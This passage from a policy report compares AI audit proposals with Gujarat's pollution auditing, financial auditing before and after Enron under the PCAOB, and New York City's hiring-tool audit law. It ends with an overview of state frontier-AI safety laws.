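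Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but kept letting factories certify themselves. In 2025 the national government issued rules under which a designated agency certifies environmental auditors, who are then randomly assigned to factories (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). But the rules do not address conflicts of interest that come from how auditors are paid (Mongabay India, *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025).

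### Could AI audits work the same way?

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI auditing, cites the Gujarat experiment to argue that companies should ideally not select or directly pay their auditors. The White House Accord has the opposite arrangement.

In an AI version of the Gujarat system, developers would pay into a fund, a public body would set the fees and assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a random part of the work. Two audits a year for each of the Accord's six signatories would cost $6 million a year at $500,000 per audit, which is within Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a limited audit. Repeating a fifth of the work would add about $1.2 million, and frontier developers could easily afford the total.

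Brundage and colleagues also recommend public registers of auditors' conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between an auditor and its client, and limits on selling the client other services. These measures would help, but Gujarat's experience suggests that they cannot replace changing who chooses and pays the auditor. False reports continued there even though everyone knew that factories paid their auditors and the three-year limit was in place.

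*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that publicly appointing auditors adds bureaucracy and may cause delays. A month's wait for an auditor would matter far more to an AI developer than to a textile factory. The paper also warns that private auditors may get less access to evidence than a public authority would. These auditors may need security clearances.

Random assignment also works best with plenty of auditors. Gujarat had dozens of firms that could all take the same measurements, while the few evaluators of frontier AI have different specialities. If only two evaluators can test a model for deception, a lottery still gives the developer a 50% chance of getting the one it prefers. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. For complicated businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

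An AI audit would also be harder to repeat. Two teams that measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, and the law sets the limit. A second team could rerun an AI test if the developer kept the exact model version and settings, but there is no comparable way to score an auditor's judgement of whether managers take warnings seriously. In Gujarat, the regulations fixed the report's format and the pollutants to measure, whereas an AI developer may be able to negotiate the questions in its audit. *Outsider Oversight* gives the example of Pymetrics, a hiring-software company that helped frame the questions in its own audit.

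Bunching would be a less useful warning sign in AI. It was visible in Gujarat because auditors had filed thousands of readings that could be compared with fixed limits. A handful of developers, each with its own tests and thresholds, would not produce enough comparable results to reveal it.

The biggest difference is that Gujarat already had a regulator that could shut a factory down. In the year before the experiment, the board cut off the electricity or water at about 10% of the factories. The American government has no similar power over a developer that fails an audit under the Accord. Such a developer is in much the same position as a factory slightly over the pollution limit, and those factories hardly changed even when their auditors told the truth.

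## Financial auditing before and after Enron

Like Gujarat's factories, listed companies choose and pay their own auditors. The factories bought cheap audits from small firms, while listed companies buy expensive ones from some of the world's largest professional firms. People who want audits of AI developers most often cite the auditing of listed companies as the model.

Since the 1930s, American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have an independent accountant audit their published accounts. The auditor's staff ask banks to confirm the company's balances, count some of the goods in its warehouses and trace a sample of sales back to invoices, because they can't recheck every transaction. The auditor then states whether the accounts give a fair picture under generally accepted accounting principles, which determine, for example, when a sale counts as income. A clean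 opinion offers "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no error big enough to mislead investors.

Before 2002, government agencies and professional bodies shared the regulation of auditors (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, could take action against an auditor. But the profession wrote the auditing standards and checked whether firms followed them.

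### How Andersen audited Enron

Enron, an energy trader, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five firms that dominated auditing. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron and helped design some of its most complex deals, so Andersen's auditors had to judge their own colleagues' work.

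Enron presented one group of these deals, the Raptors, as protection against losses on its investments. If an investment fell in value, a Raptor would owe Enron the difference, so Enron would not have to report a loss. A fund run by Enron's own finance chief put $30 million into each Raptor and was promised $40 million back within six months. After that, the Raptor depended on Enron's own shares to pay what it owed. Enron was really insuring itself, and the protection would fail if Enron's share price fell along with its investments. In October 2001 Andersen decided that the accounting method it had recommended for the Raptors broke the rules, and Enron had to cut its stated net worth by $1.2 billion.

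Andersen had seen the danger long before Enron collapsed. It put the company in its "maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000. In 1999 the lead partner prepared notes for briefing Enron's audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, and wrote that many of the company's accounting practices "push limits". In February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed profits that amounted to "intelligent gambling" and the finance chief's conflicts of interest, and decided to keep Enron. A month later, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron work.

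In DeAngelo's terms, Andersen was good at discovering problems but bad at reporting them. Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived without them, but they mattered far more to the Houston partners who handled the account. A rule limiting the share of an audit firm's income from any one client would not have caught the partners' reliance on Enron.

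An inquiry for Enron's board concluded that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities. Andersen replied that the board was shifting the blame, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). The Senate investigators blamed both the firm and the board. Andersen had told the audit committee about risky accounting once or twice a year, and no director objected or asked for a second opinion. The White House Accord also relies on a committee of directors to act on what the auditor reports.

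### Peer review and Andersen's collapse

Accounting firms reviewed each other's work every three years (CNN Money, 2002). Deloitte reviewed 240 of Andersen's audits for the year to August 2001, and extended its review because of Enron. It criticised some of Andersen's paperwork and its communication with audit committees (Accountancy Age, *Andersen audits slated by DTT*, 2002), but passed the firm, concluding that its quality controls gave reasonable assurance of meeting professional standards. The Los Angeles Times reported the result a month after Enron's bankruptcy (*Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*).

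Deloitte may have been right that most of Andersen's audits were sound. But a large firm that gave a rival a failing review could expect an equally harsh review of its own work, and a scandal at one firm would embarrass them all. INPO, the nuclear industry's body, also uses peer reviewers, but an insurer and a regulator back up its findings.

Clients learned something from peer reviews of audit firms. *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found that firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after critical ones. Most of those firms were small, so the finding doesn't establish that the largest firms judged each other honestly.

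After Andersen learned that the SEC was investigating Enron, its staff destroyed thousands of documents. In June 2002, after a six-week trial, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice (Brickey 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*). Andersen gave up auditing listed companies, and nearly all of its 85,000 employees left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then the firm had collapsed. Only four large audit firms remained, known as the Big Four. Regulators have been wary of destroying another one, which makes their most severe threat less credible, as it was for the television regulator in Braithwaite's example.

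### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted overstating its profits by billions of dollars. Much of what Andersen did for Enron would now be illegal. An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial computer systems, run its internal audit or provide several other services, though it may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The lead partner must hand over the account after five years.

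The Act gave the power to hire, pay and dismiss the auditor to the audit committee, whose members may take no fees from the company except for serving on the board. This protects auditors from retaliation by the finance chief, but the company they audit still pays them. The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the accounts, and one who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years. In the deterrence formula, the threat of prison adds a personal component to F that the company can't bear on an executive's behalf.

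The largest change was the creation of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors. It is a non-profit corporation under the SEC's supervision. Firms must register with it before they can audit listed companies. The board writes auditing standards and can fine, suspend or expel firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. Foreign firms are also subject to inspection, although China kept the board's inspectors out for a long time.

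Listed companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees. For 2026, listed companies owed $280.3 million and brokers $25.7 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* (2025). As a result, neither an audit firm nor its client can withhold funding from the firm's inspector.

The board must publish a report on each inspection, but it keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) released withheld parts of two earlier reports for this reason. Publishing the criticism is one of the middle steps that Braithwaite's pyramid calls for, because it hurts a firm's reputation without putting it out of business.

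### Did inspections improve audits?

If investors trust a company's accounts more, its share price should move more when profits turn out higher or lower than expected. Researchers estimate this with an equation of roughly the form

price change = a + b × earnings surprise

where b measures how strongly investors respond. Suppose profits beat forecasts by an amount that would add 5% to the value of the shares if everyone believed the accounts. Sceptical investors might raise the price by only 2%. If they came to trust the auditor more, they might raise it by 3%.

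*Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* compares how investors' responses to earnings surprises changed at companies that had just come under the new inspection system and at companies still waiting. Inspections started at different times depending on when a company's financial year ended, who audited it and when the board reached that auditor. Investors' responses rose significantly once inspections began. The comparison is good at separating the effect of inspections from that of other changes after Enron, such as the new prison terms, because those followed a different timetable. But investors had also believed Enron's accounts, so their stronger responses do not establish that companies' accounts became more accurate.

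*The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that about half of the small firms auditing listed companies, more than 600 in all, stopped doing so between 2001 and 2008. Those that left had worse records than those that stayed. After switching auditors, their former clients were more likely to get a warning that the company might go out of business. This suggests that the new auditors were tougher, though they may just have been more cautious with clients they didn't know.

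Lennox and Pittman (2010) found a less favourable result in *Auditing the Auditors*. Clients had responded to the old peer reviews when choosing an auditor, but they did not respond to the board's reports. Lennox and Pittman think the secrecy about quality controls is partly to blame. Inspections can still improve audits if clients ignore the reports, but the pressure then has to come from the board.

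### What the deficiency rates measure

The board's best-known statistic is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the figures for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
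| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These rates probably overstate how many audits are bad, because the board mostly picks audits it considers risky. A deficiency means that the auditor signed without enough evidence to know whether the accounts were right. It doesn't mean that they were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on KPMG. Still, a quarter of the inspected Big Four audits were deficient in 2023, two decades after the reform. Audits of brokers did worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of those they checked in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

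EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the board, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), Kramer calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a Big Four rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, about twice the actual figure. Luck in the draw is an unlikely explanation for EY's fall, with odds of about 1 in 6,000, but the board could also have chosen easier audits or judged them more leniently.

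Kramer also noticed that the board had dated all four reports on the same day a year earlier, but this time dated them between 21 May and 22 July, with EY's last. Firms can challenge a draft in private, so the board may have removed some of its inspectors' findings. Kramer admits that this is speculation, and the law keeps such challenges secret. The board's new chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and neither the board nor the SEC has said whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm.

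The Big Four's deficiency rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, before it rose to 26%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). These earlier figures make the trend even harder to interpret, because the board's leadership changed in between and the pandemic disrupted audits. A deficiency rate can fall because auditors improve or because inspectors become more lenient. In Gujarat, economists could tell the two apart because a second team repeated the measurements, but nobody repeats the board's inspections.

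### KPMG's stolen lists and Wirecard's missing cash

Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Some came from a former board employee whom KPMG had hired, and later ones came from a current board employee who wanted a job at the firm. KPMG staff rechecked the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived. A KPMG partner reported the leak in 2017, and the firm dismissed the people responsible. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle with the SEC, which had also found KPMG auditors cheating on training exams.

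KPMG's inspection results had been poor, so its scheme to obtain confidential lists of the audits due for inspection suggests that the firm feared the inspections. The scheme also meant that inspectors were checking audits KPMG had prepared for them. Staff who move between the overseer and the firms bring useful knowledge, but in this case they also brought the lists.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The money was supposedly in bank accounts that trustees held in Asia. Asking a bank directly whether the money is there is among the most basic steps in an audit, but the *Financial Times* reported that EY had not done this with one of the banks for several years. Journalists had published allegations of fraud long before the collapse, but the German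 financial regulator responded by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

Germany had compulsory audits, established standards and a public overseer for auditors when EY audited Wirecard. In 2023, long after shareholders had lost their money, the overseer fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients in Germany for two years. The PCAOB would not normally have inspected the Wirecard audit because the company's shares were not listed in the United States. In the deterrence formula, p was 1 because EY audited the company every year, but q was close to zero until the end.

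### The board under pressure

The PCAOB is independent of the firms it inspects, but not necessarily of politicians. Congress originally let the SEC remove board members only for serious misconduct. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that protection (Federal News Network, *What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act ruling means to agencies*, 2010), so the SEC can now dismiss them at will.

The PCAOB's power to punish is also in doubt. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that when the SEC seeks to fine someone for fraud, that person has a right to a jury trial. The SEC can take such cases to federal court instead, but the PCAOB has no legal power to do so, as Bloomberg Government's *Audit Watchdog’s Future at Risk After Supreme Court’s SEC Ruling* (2024) points out. If courts apply the same rule to the PCAOB, Congress would have to change the law before it could fine anyone who refused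 to settle.

Two accountants are making this argument in court, and they also challenge how the board is funded and how its members are appointed. They face expulsion from the profession and fines of more than $1 million each, according to NCLA's *John Doe v. PCAOB Plaintiffs Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). The Trump administration has defended the board in the case. In June 2026 an appeals court decided only that one accountant could not sue anonymously, as King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) explains. Another Supreme Court ruling in 2026 limited the right to a jury to binding fines, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026), lower courts still disagree about which agencies' cases require a jury.

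House Republicans tried in 2025 to abolish the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed the plan from the budget bill. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The board cut its 2026 budget by 9% to $362.1 million and roughly halved its members' pay (Bloomberg Government, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). It has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still accept (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

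The board has also proposed dropping a rule that would make the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. On 2 November 2026 the SEC approved an amended quality-control standard, which takes effect on 15 December. In August the board said it would close the office that represents investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

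The board's new leadership says it wants better inspections. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use firms' own assessments to find the riskiest audits, which could let them inspect more, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). In November the board created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). Some critics of the old board also had reasonable complaints. *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator* (Ho, 2026) reports that Christina Ho, a member for more than four years, complained of unchecked spending and inefficient inspections. But using firms' own assessments means relying more on the firms being inspected, and the public will have only the deficiency rates to judge the results.

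### An "auditor of auditors" for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar body for AI, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, the formal recognition that an auditor is competent and independent. Some American bills would also have the government register or license AI auditors. The proposal addresses a gap, since no one now checks whether an AI evaluator did its work properly. But the PCAOB relies on several things that AI safety mostly lacks.

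Accounting has detailed rules on what a company's figures should mean, and outsiders can confirm many of those figures. A bank can tell an auditor how much money a company has, but no equivalent outsider can confirm that a developer's biological-weapons filter is on in every version of its model. False accounts tend to be discovered when the cash runs out, whereas a weak filter may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

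A financial auditor works from invoices and ledgers that staff made at the time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight of AI begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. Before an AI board could say what a good audit looks like, it might therefore need to specify which tests, changes and decisions a developer must log.

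The United States has hundreds of thousands of licensed accountants, but perhaps only a few hundred specialist evaluators of frontier AI. A board overseeing AI auditors could not easily expel one of the few competent ones, much as regulators would hesitate to lose one of the Big Four. It would also have only 12 audits a year to inspect if each of the Accord's six signatories had two, whereas the PCAOB reviewed 256 Big Four audits in 2025. A fall in the deficiency rate from 20% to 8% would then mean a change from two or three bad audits to one, which could easily be chance. With so few audits, however, the board could examine every one and repeat part of the work itself, which the PCAOB would never have the resources to do.

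Investors can sue an auditor who approves false accounts, so a careless audit can cost the audit firm far more than the fee it earned. A cyberattack victim who can't identify the AI model involved can't sue the auditor of the model's developer. Without a law that made AI auditors liable, most of the pressure on them would have to come from the board overseeing them, and any power it had to fine them could face the same constitutional challenge as the PCAOB's.

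Congress made financial audits compulsory in 1933 and 1934, before the profession had agreed on a set of auditing standards. In 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of assets, including goods in warehouses that did not exist. Its auditors had not inspected the goods because common practice did not require it. The profession then made inspecting stock and confirming debts with customers a normal part of an audit, and it adopted general auditing standards a decade later. If Congress had waited for those standards, auditors would have had much less practice to base them on.

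Settled standards were not enough to stop Enron. According to notes from a 2001 briefing by Andersen, accounting rules had "not kept up" with the company's practices in several areas. Enron was inventing new kinds of deals, and its auditor had to judge them without clear precedents. AI auditors lack clear precedents for almost everything they examine, so they need even more protection from their clients than Andersen's auditors did.

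But accountants took decades to learn, mainly from frauds that had already cost investors their money. AI auditors would have to learn faster and from smaller failures, such as the break-ins of summer 2026. Developers would need to report those failures, and auditors would need to share what they missed. Whoever does the early audits will also shape the auditing standards. American accountants wrote their own until Congress gave the job to the PCAOB. An AI board could start from what evaluators already do, but from the beginning it would need the power to overrule both the evaluators and the developers who pay them.

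## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first place in the world to require independent audits of commercial AI systems. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has applied to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Like Congress in the 1930s, the city made audits compulsory before auditors had agreed on standards. The city has no body like the PCAOB to check the auditors' work, and employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

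### What employers must do

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. Its guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to assess candidates, but only if they replace human judgement or "substantially" assist it. A tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a person's opinion.

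The law can cover a program that rejects applications in the first round, even if people make the final choice, but it does not cover a program that looks for people to invite to apply. It applies only to jobs located at an office in the city at least part of the time and to remote jobs attached to a city office.

An employer can use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex and race within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a human reviewer instead, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one protecting disabled people, gives the candidate that right.

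The auditor may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool. DCWP does not approve auditors, and the employer hires its own. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, according to the payroll company ADP TotalSource (2026). Fines build up daily, and *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a year-long breach could cost $547,500. The paper adds that the law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting, which could make the total much larger.

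### The impact ratio

The rules that DCWP (2023) adopted that April compare how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool advances 300 of 600 men (50%) and 140 of 400 women (35%). Men have the higher selection rate, so the women's impact ratio is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.70. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race and combinations of the two, such as Black women, but not age or disability.

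American officials who enforce discrimination law have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Local Law 144 uses the same ratio but sets no minimum, so the employer in the example must publish the 0.70 but can then keep using the tool under this law. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but different agencies enforce them.

The rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data, even if the others were hiring for quite different jobs. Suppose the employer in the example joins a pool with the vendor's other clients, whose applicants did equally well regardless of sex:

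| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 300 of 600 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 0.70 |
| The vendor's other clients | 2,700 of 5,400 (50%) | 1,800 of 3,600 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled audit | 3,000 of 6,000 (50%) | 1,940 of 4,000 (48.5%) | 0.97 |

The employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.97, but a woman who reads it learns nothing about her chances at that company. Even an accurate ratio doesn't measure whether the tool finds good workers, since a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.

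### The search for audits

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits. The students acted like keen job seekers and spent up to half an hour on each employer. The study confirmed audits at only 18 employers and notices at 13, and 11 employers had both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other employers, such as those that hire warehouse workers.

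These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool was exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor, might have done an audit and kept the results private, or might have posted them somewhere hard to find. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

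Most of the uncertainty comes from the word "substantially". Even if two companies buy the same tool, one can be exempt because its managers say they give the score less weight than the interview. Nobody outside the company can see how much weight they actually give it. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors in a companion study, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in the city published ratios below 0.8 and later removed the report, though perhaps only because it had stopped using the tool.

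Publishing an audit with no pass mark can be riskier for an employer than withholding it if the result is bad. Publication gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is small and unlikely. Even a 1% chance of a $547,500 fine would mean an expected penalty of about $5,500.

### Auditors without data

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. The law puts its duties on employers, but vendors often hold the data, so an auditor may need records from a company that isn't obliged to provide them. Some vendors cited trade secrets or applicants' privacy as reasons not to share data, and confidentiality agreements also made it harder to get. One auditor described being "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data.

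Some employers had never recorded their applicants' race or sex. The rules forbid guessing either, but auditors reported that people in the field still inferred both from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because women make up half the country's population.

The rules also leave auditors a lot of choice about which records to examine. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The published summary must explain where the data came from, but readers can't check whether a different selection would have given worse results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the tool and how to interpret the results.

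Auditors disagreed about their own role. Some helped clients collect data and fix problems before auditing them. Others thought an independent auditor should never give advice, and a few avoided the word "auditor" for that reason. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit, although DCWP's guide rules out anyone who works for the employer. American law bans the auditors of listed companies from much of this consulting, but in New York no one was checking which services an auditor sold.

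### The Comptroller checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review that called DCWP's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the review, reports that DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

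If all 17 were real, DCWP caught about 6% of them, which would be a very low q in the deterrence formula. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 17 included doubts about the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and what companies had posted. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The sample contained only companies that had published something, and DCWP had taken their names from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so a company that published nothing was even less likely to be caught.

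DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but complaints often didn't reach it. The state's auditors made test calls to 311, the city's phone line for public services, and 75% of the calls never got to the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

Better phone lines would only partly fix the shortage of complaints. Rejected applicants seldom know that software made the decision, let alone how much weight a manager gave it. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but an employer that ignores the notice requirement will not have given them this information. The low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence of how many employers were breaking the law.

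The department also lacked expertise. Mayuga (2025), its commissioner at the time, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the job. The city's technology office had experts and had advised on the rules, but DLA Piper reports that the department did not consult them when it judged companies' audits. The department also did not use its own written procedure for investigations.

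DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources made it rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and it would not commit to investigating all 17 potential violations.

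Wright and colleagues read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's review, according to Timko and Schmidt's summary, found that the law allows this. The department needed no special powers to read company websites, as the students had done.

### A tougher department in 2026

New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, appointed Sam Levine to run DCWP in 2026. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. In an autumn speech on regulating AI, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and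 protections*.

These changes may already affect employers who have not been fined, because several large law firms have told clients that the risk of punishment has risen. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies in April to reassess how they comply with the city's rules. These firms sell compliance advice, so they have a reason to emphasise that risk. For the hiring law, the extra analysts would help most if DCWP reversed its decision not to look for violations on its own initiative.

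New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. Nobody yet knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, and the study could provide evidence missing from the audits.

### What the law achieved

One auditor Groves and colleagues interviewed compared the law to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but makes the later ones better. The comparison has some merit. Employers had little reason to pay for an outside audit of a hiring tool before 2023. The law created a market for these audits and gave auditors practice in negotiating for data and explaining unwelcome results. By November 2024, researchers had found 116 published audits, far more than in the law's first months.

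Those audits give researchers and rival vendors figures they would not otherwise have, although employers with good results are probably more likely to publish. Some auditors said the process made clients write down what their tools did and discuss how to use them. Wright and colleagues, who otherwise criticize the law, think this is the most likely way for it to improve the industry.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some other employers had stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. It is hard to know whether applicants benefited, because a human recruiter may be more biased than the software, and the law requires no audit of human recruiters.

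The obvious fixes depend on each other. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that gives applicants a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer uses it. That would make it much harder to claim an exemption, but an employer could still publish a terrible ratio and keep using the tool. A pass mark would prevent that, but it would also give employers with bad results more reason to hide them unless the city was likely to catch them. A public register of tools and audits would make missing audits easier to spot, since DCWP would no longer have to search thousands of websites.

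### How far a city can reach

New York City can fine a national company for how it fills jobs in the city, but it can't require audits for the company's jobs in Ohio. The company can stop using hiring software for New York jobs and keep it everywhere else, as one employer told Wright and colleagues it had done. The notice requirement also covers only city residents, so someone who lives in New Jersey and applies for a job in Manhattan has no right to a notice.

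Vendors are harder for the city to regulate. Most are based elsewhere, and discrimination law focuses on the employer who makes the decision, so the city placed no duties on vendors. It can still pressure them through their customers. If a vendor refuses to provide data, New York employers can't legally use its tool for covered decisions, and the vendor may lose their business. This pressure seems to have had some effect, since five of the first 19 audits that researchers found came from vendors, which had no obligation to publish anything. But a small employer has little power over a large software company and may have to accept whatever audit the vendor offers.

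A state can cover more employers and set stronger rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned uses that discriminate, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Illinois thus prohibits the harm that New York's audit law only requires employers to measure. State laws on frontier AI put duties directly on developers, so an auditor would not have to get the evidence through the developer's customers.

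## American laws and bills that require audits of AI developers

By December 2026, three states had passed safety laws for frontier developers. California and New York require companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, and Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028. Members of Congress have proposed bills to require audits nationally, but Congress has not passed any of them.

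### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk tests and explain how far outsiders took part in them. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

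New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to match California's law more closely, but some differences remain. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

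*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that an early law may require the wrong precautions, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own precautions. In return, they must disclose evidence that the government can check and legislators can use to write better rules later. Three contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but are no longer detached from it.

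So far California has mostly trusted AI developers to comply with SB 53 rather than checking that they do. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to include a filter against biological weapons in every version of its model, but one customer's version lacks it. The developer would have broken the law, but the state has no inspectors who would discover this. Officials would probably learn of it only from an employee or after an accident. The law bars retaliation against employees who report such dangers.

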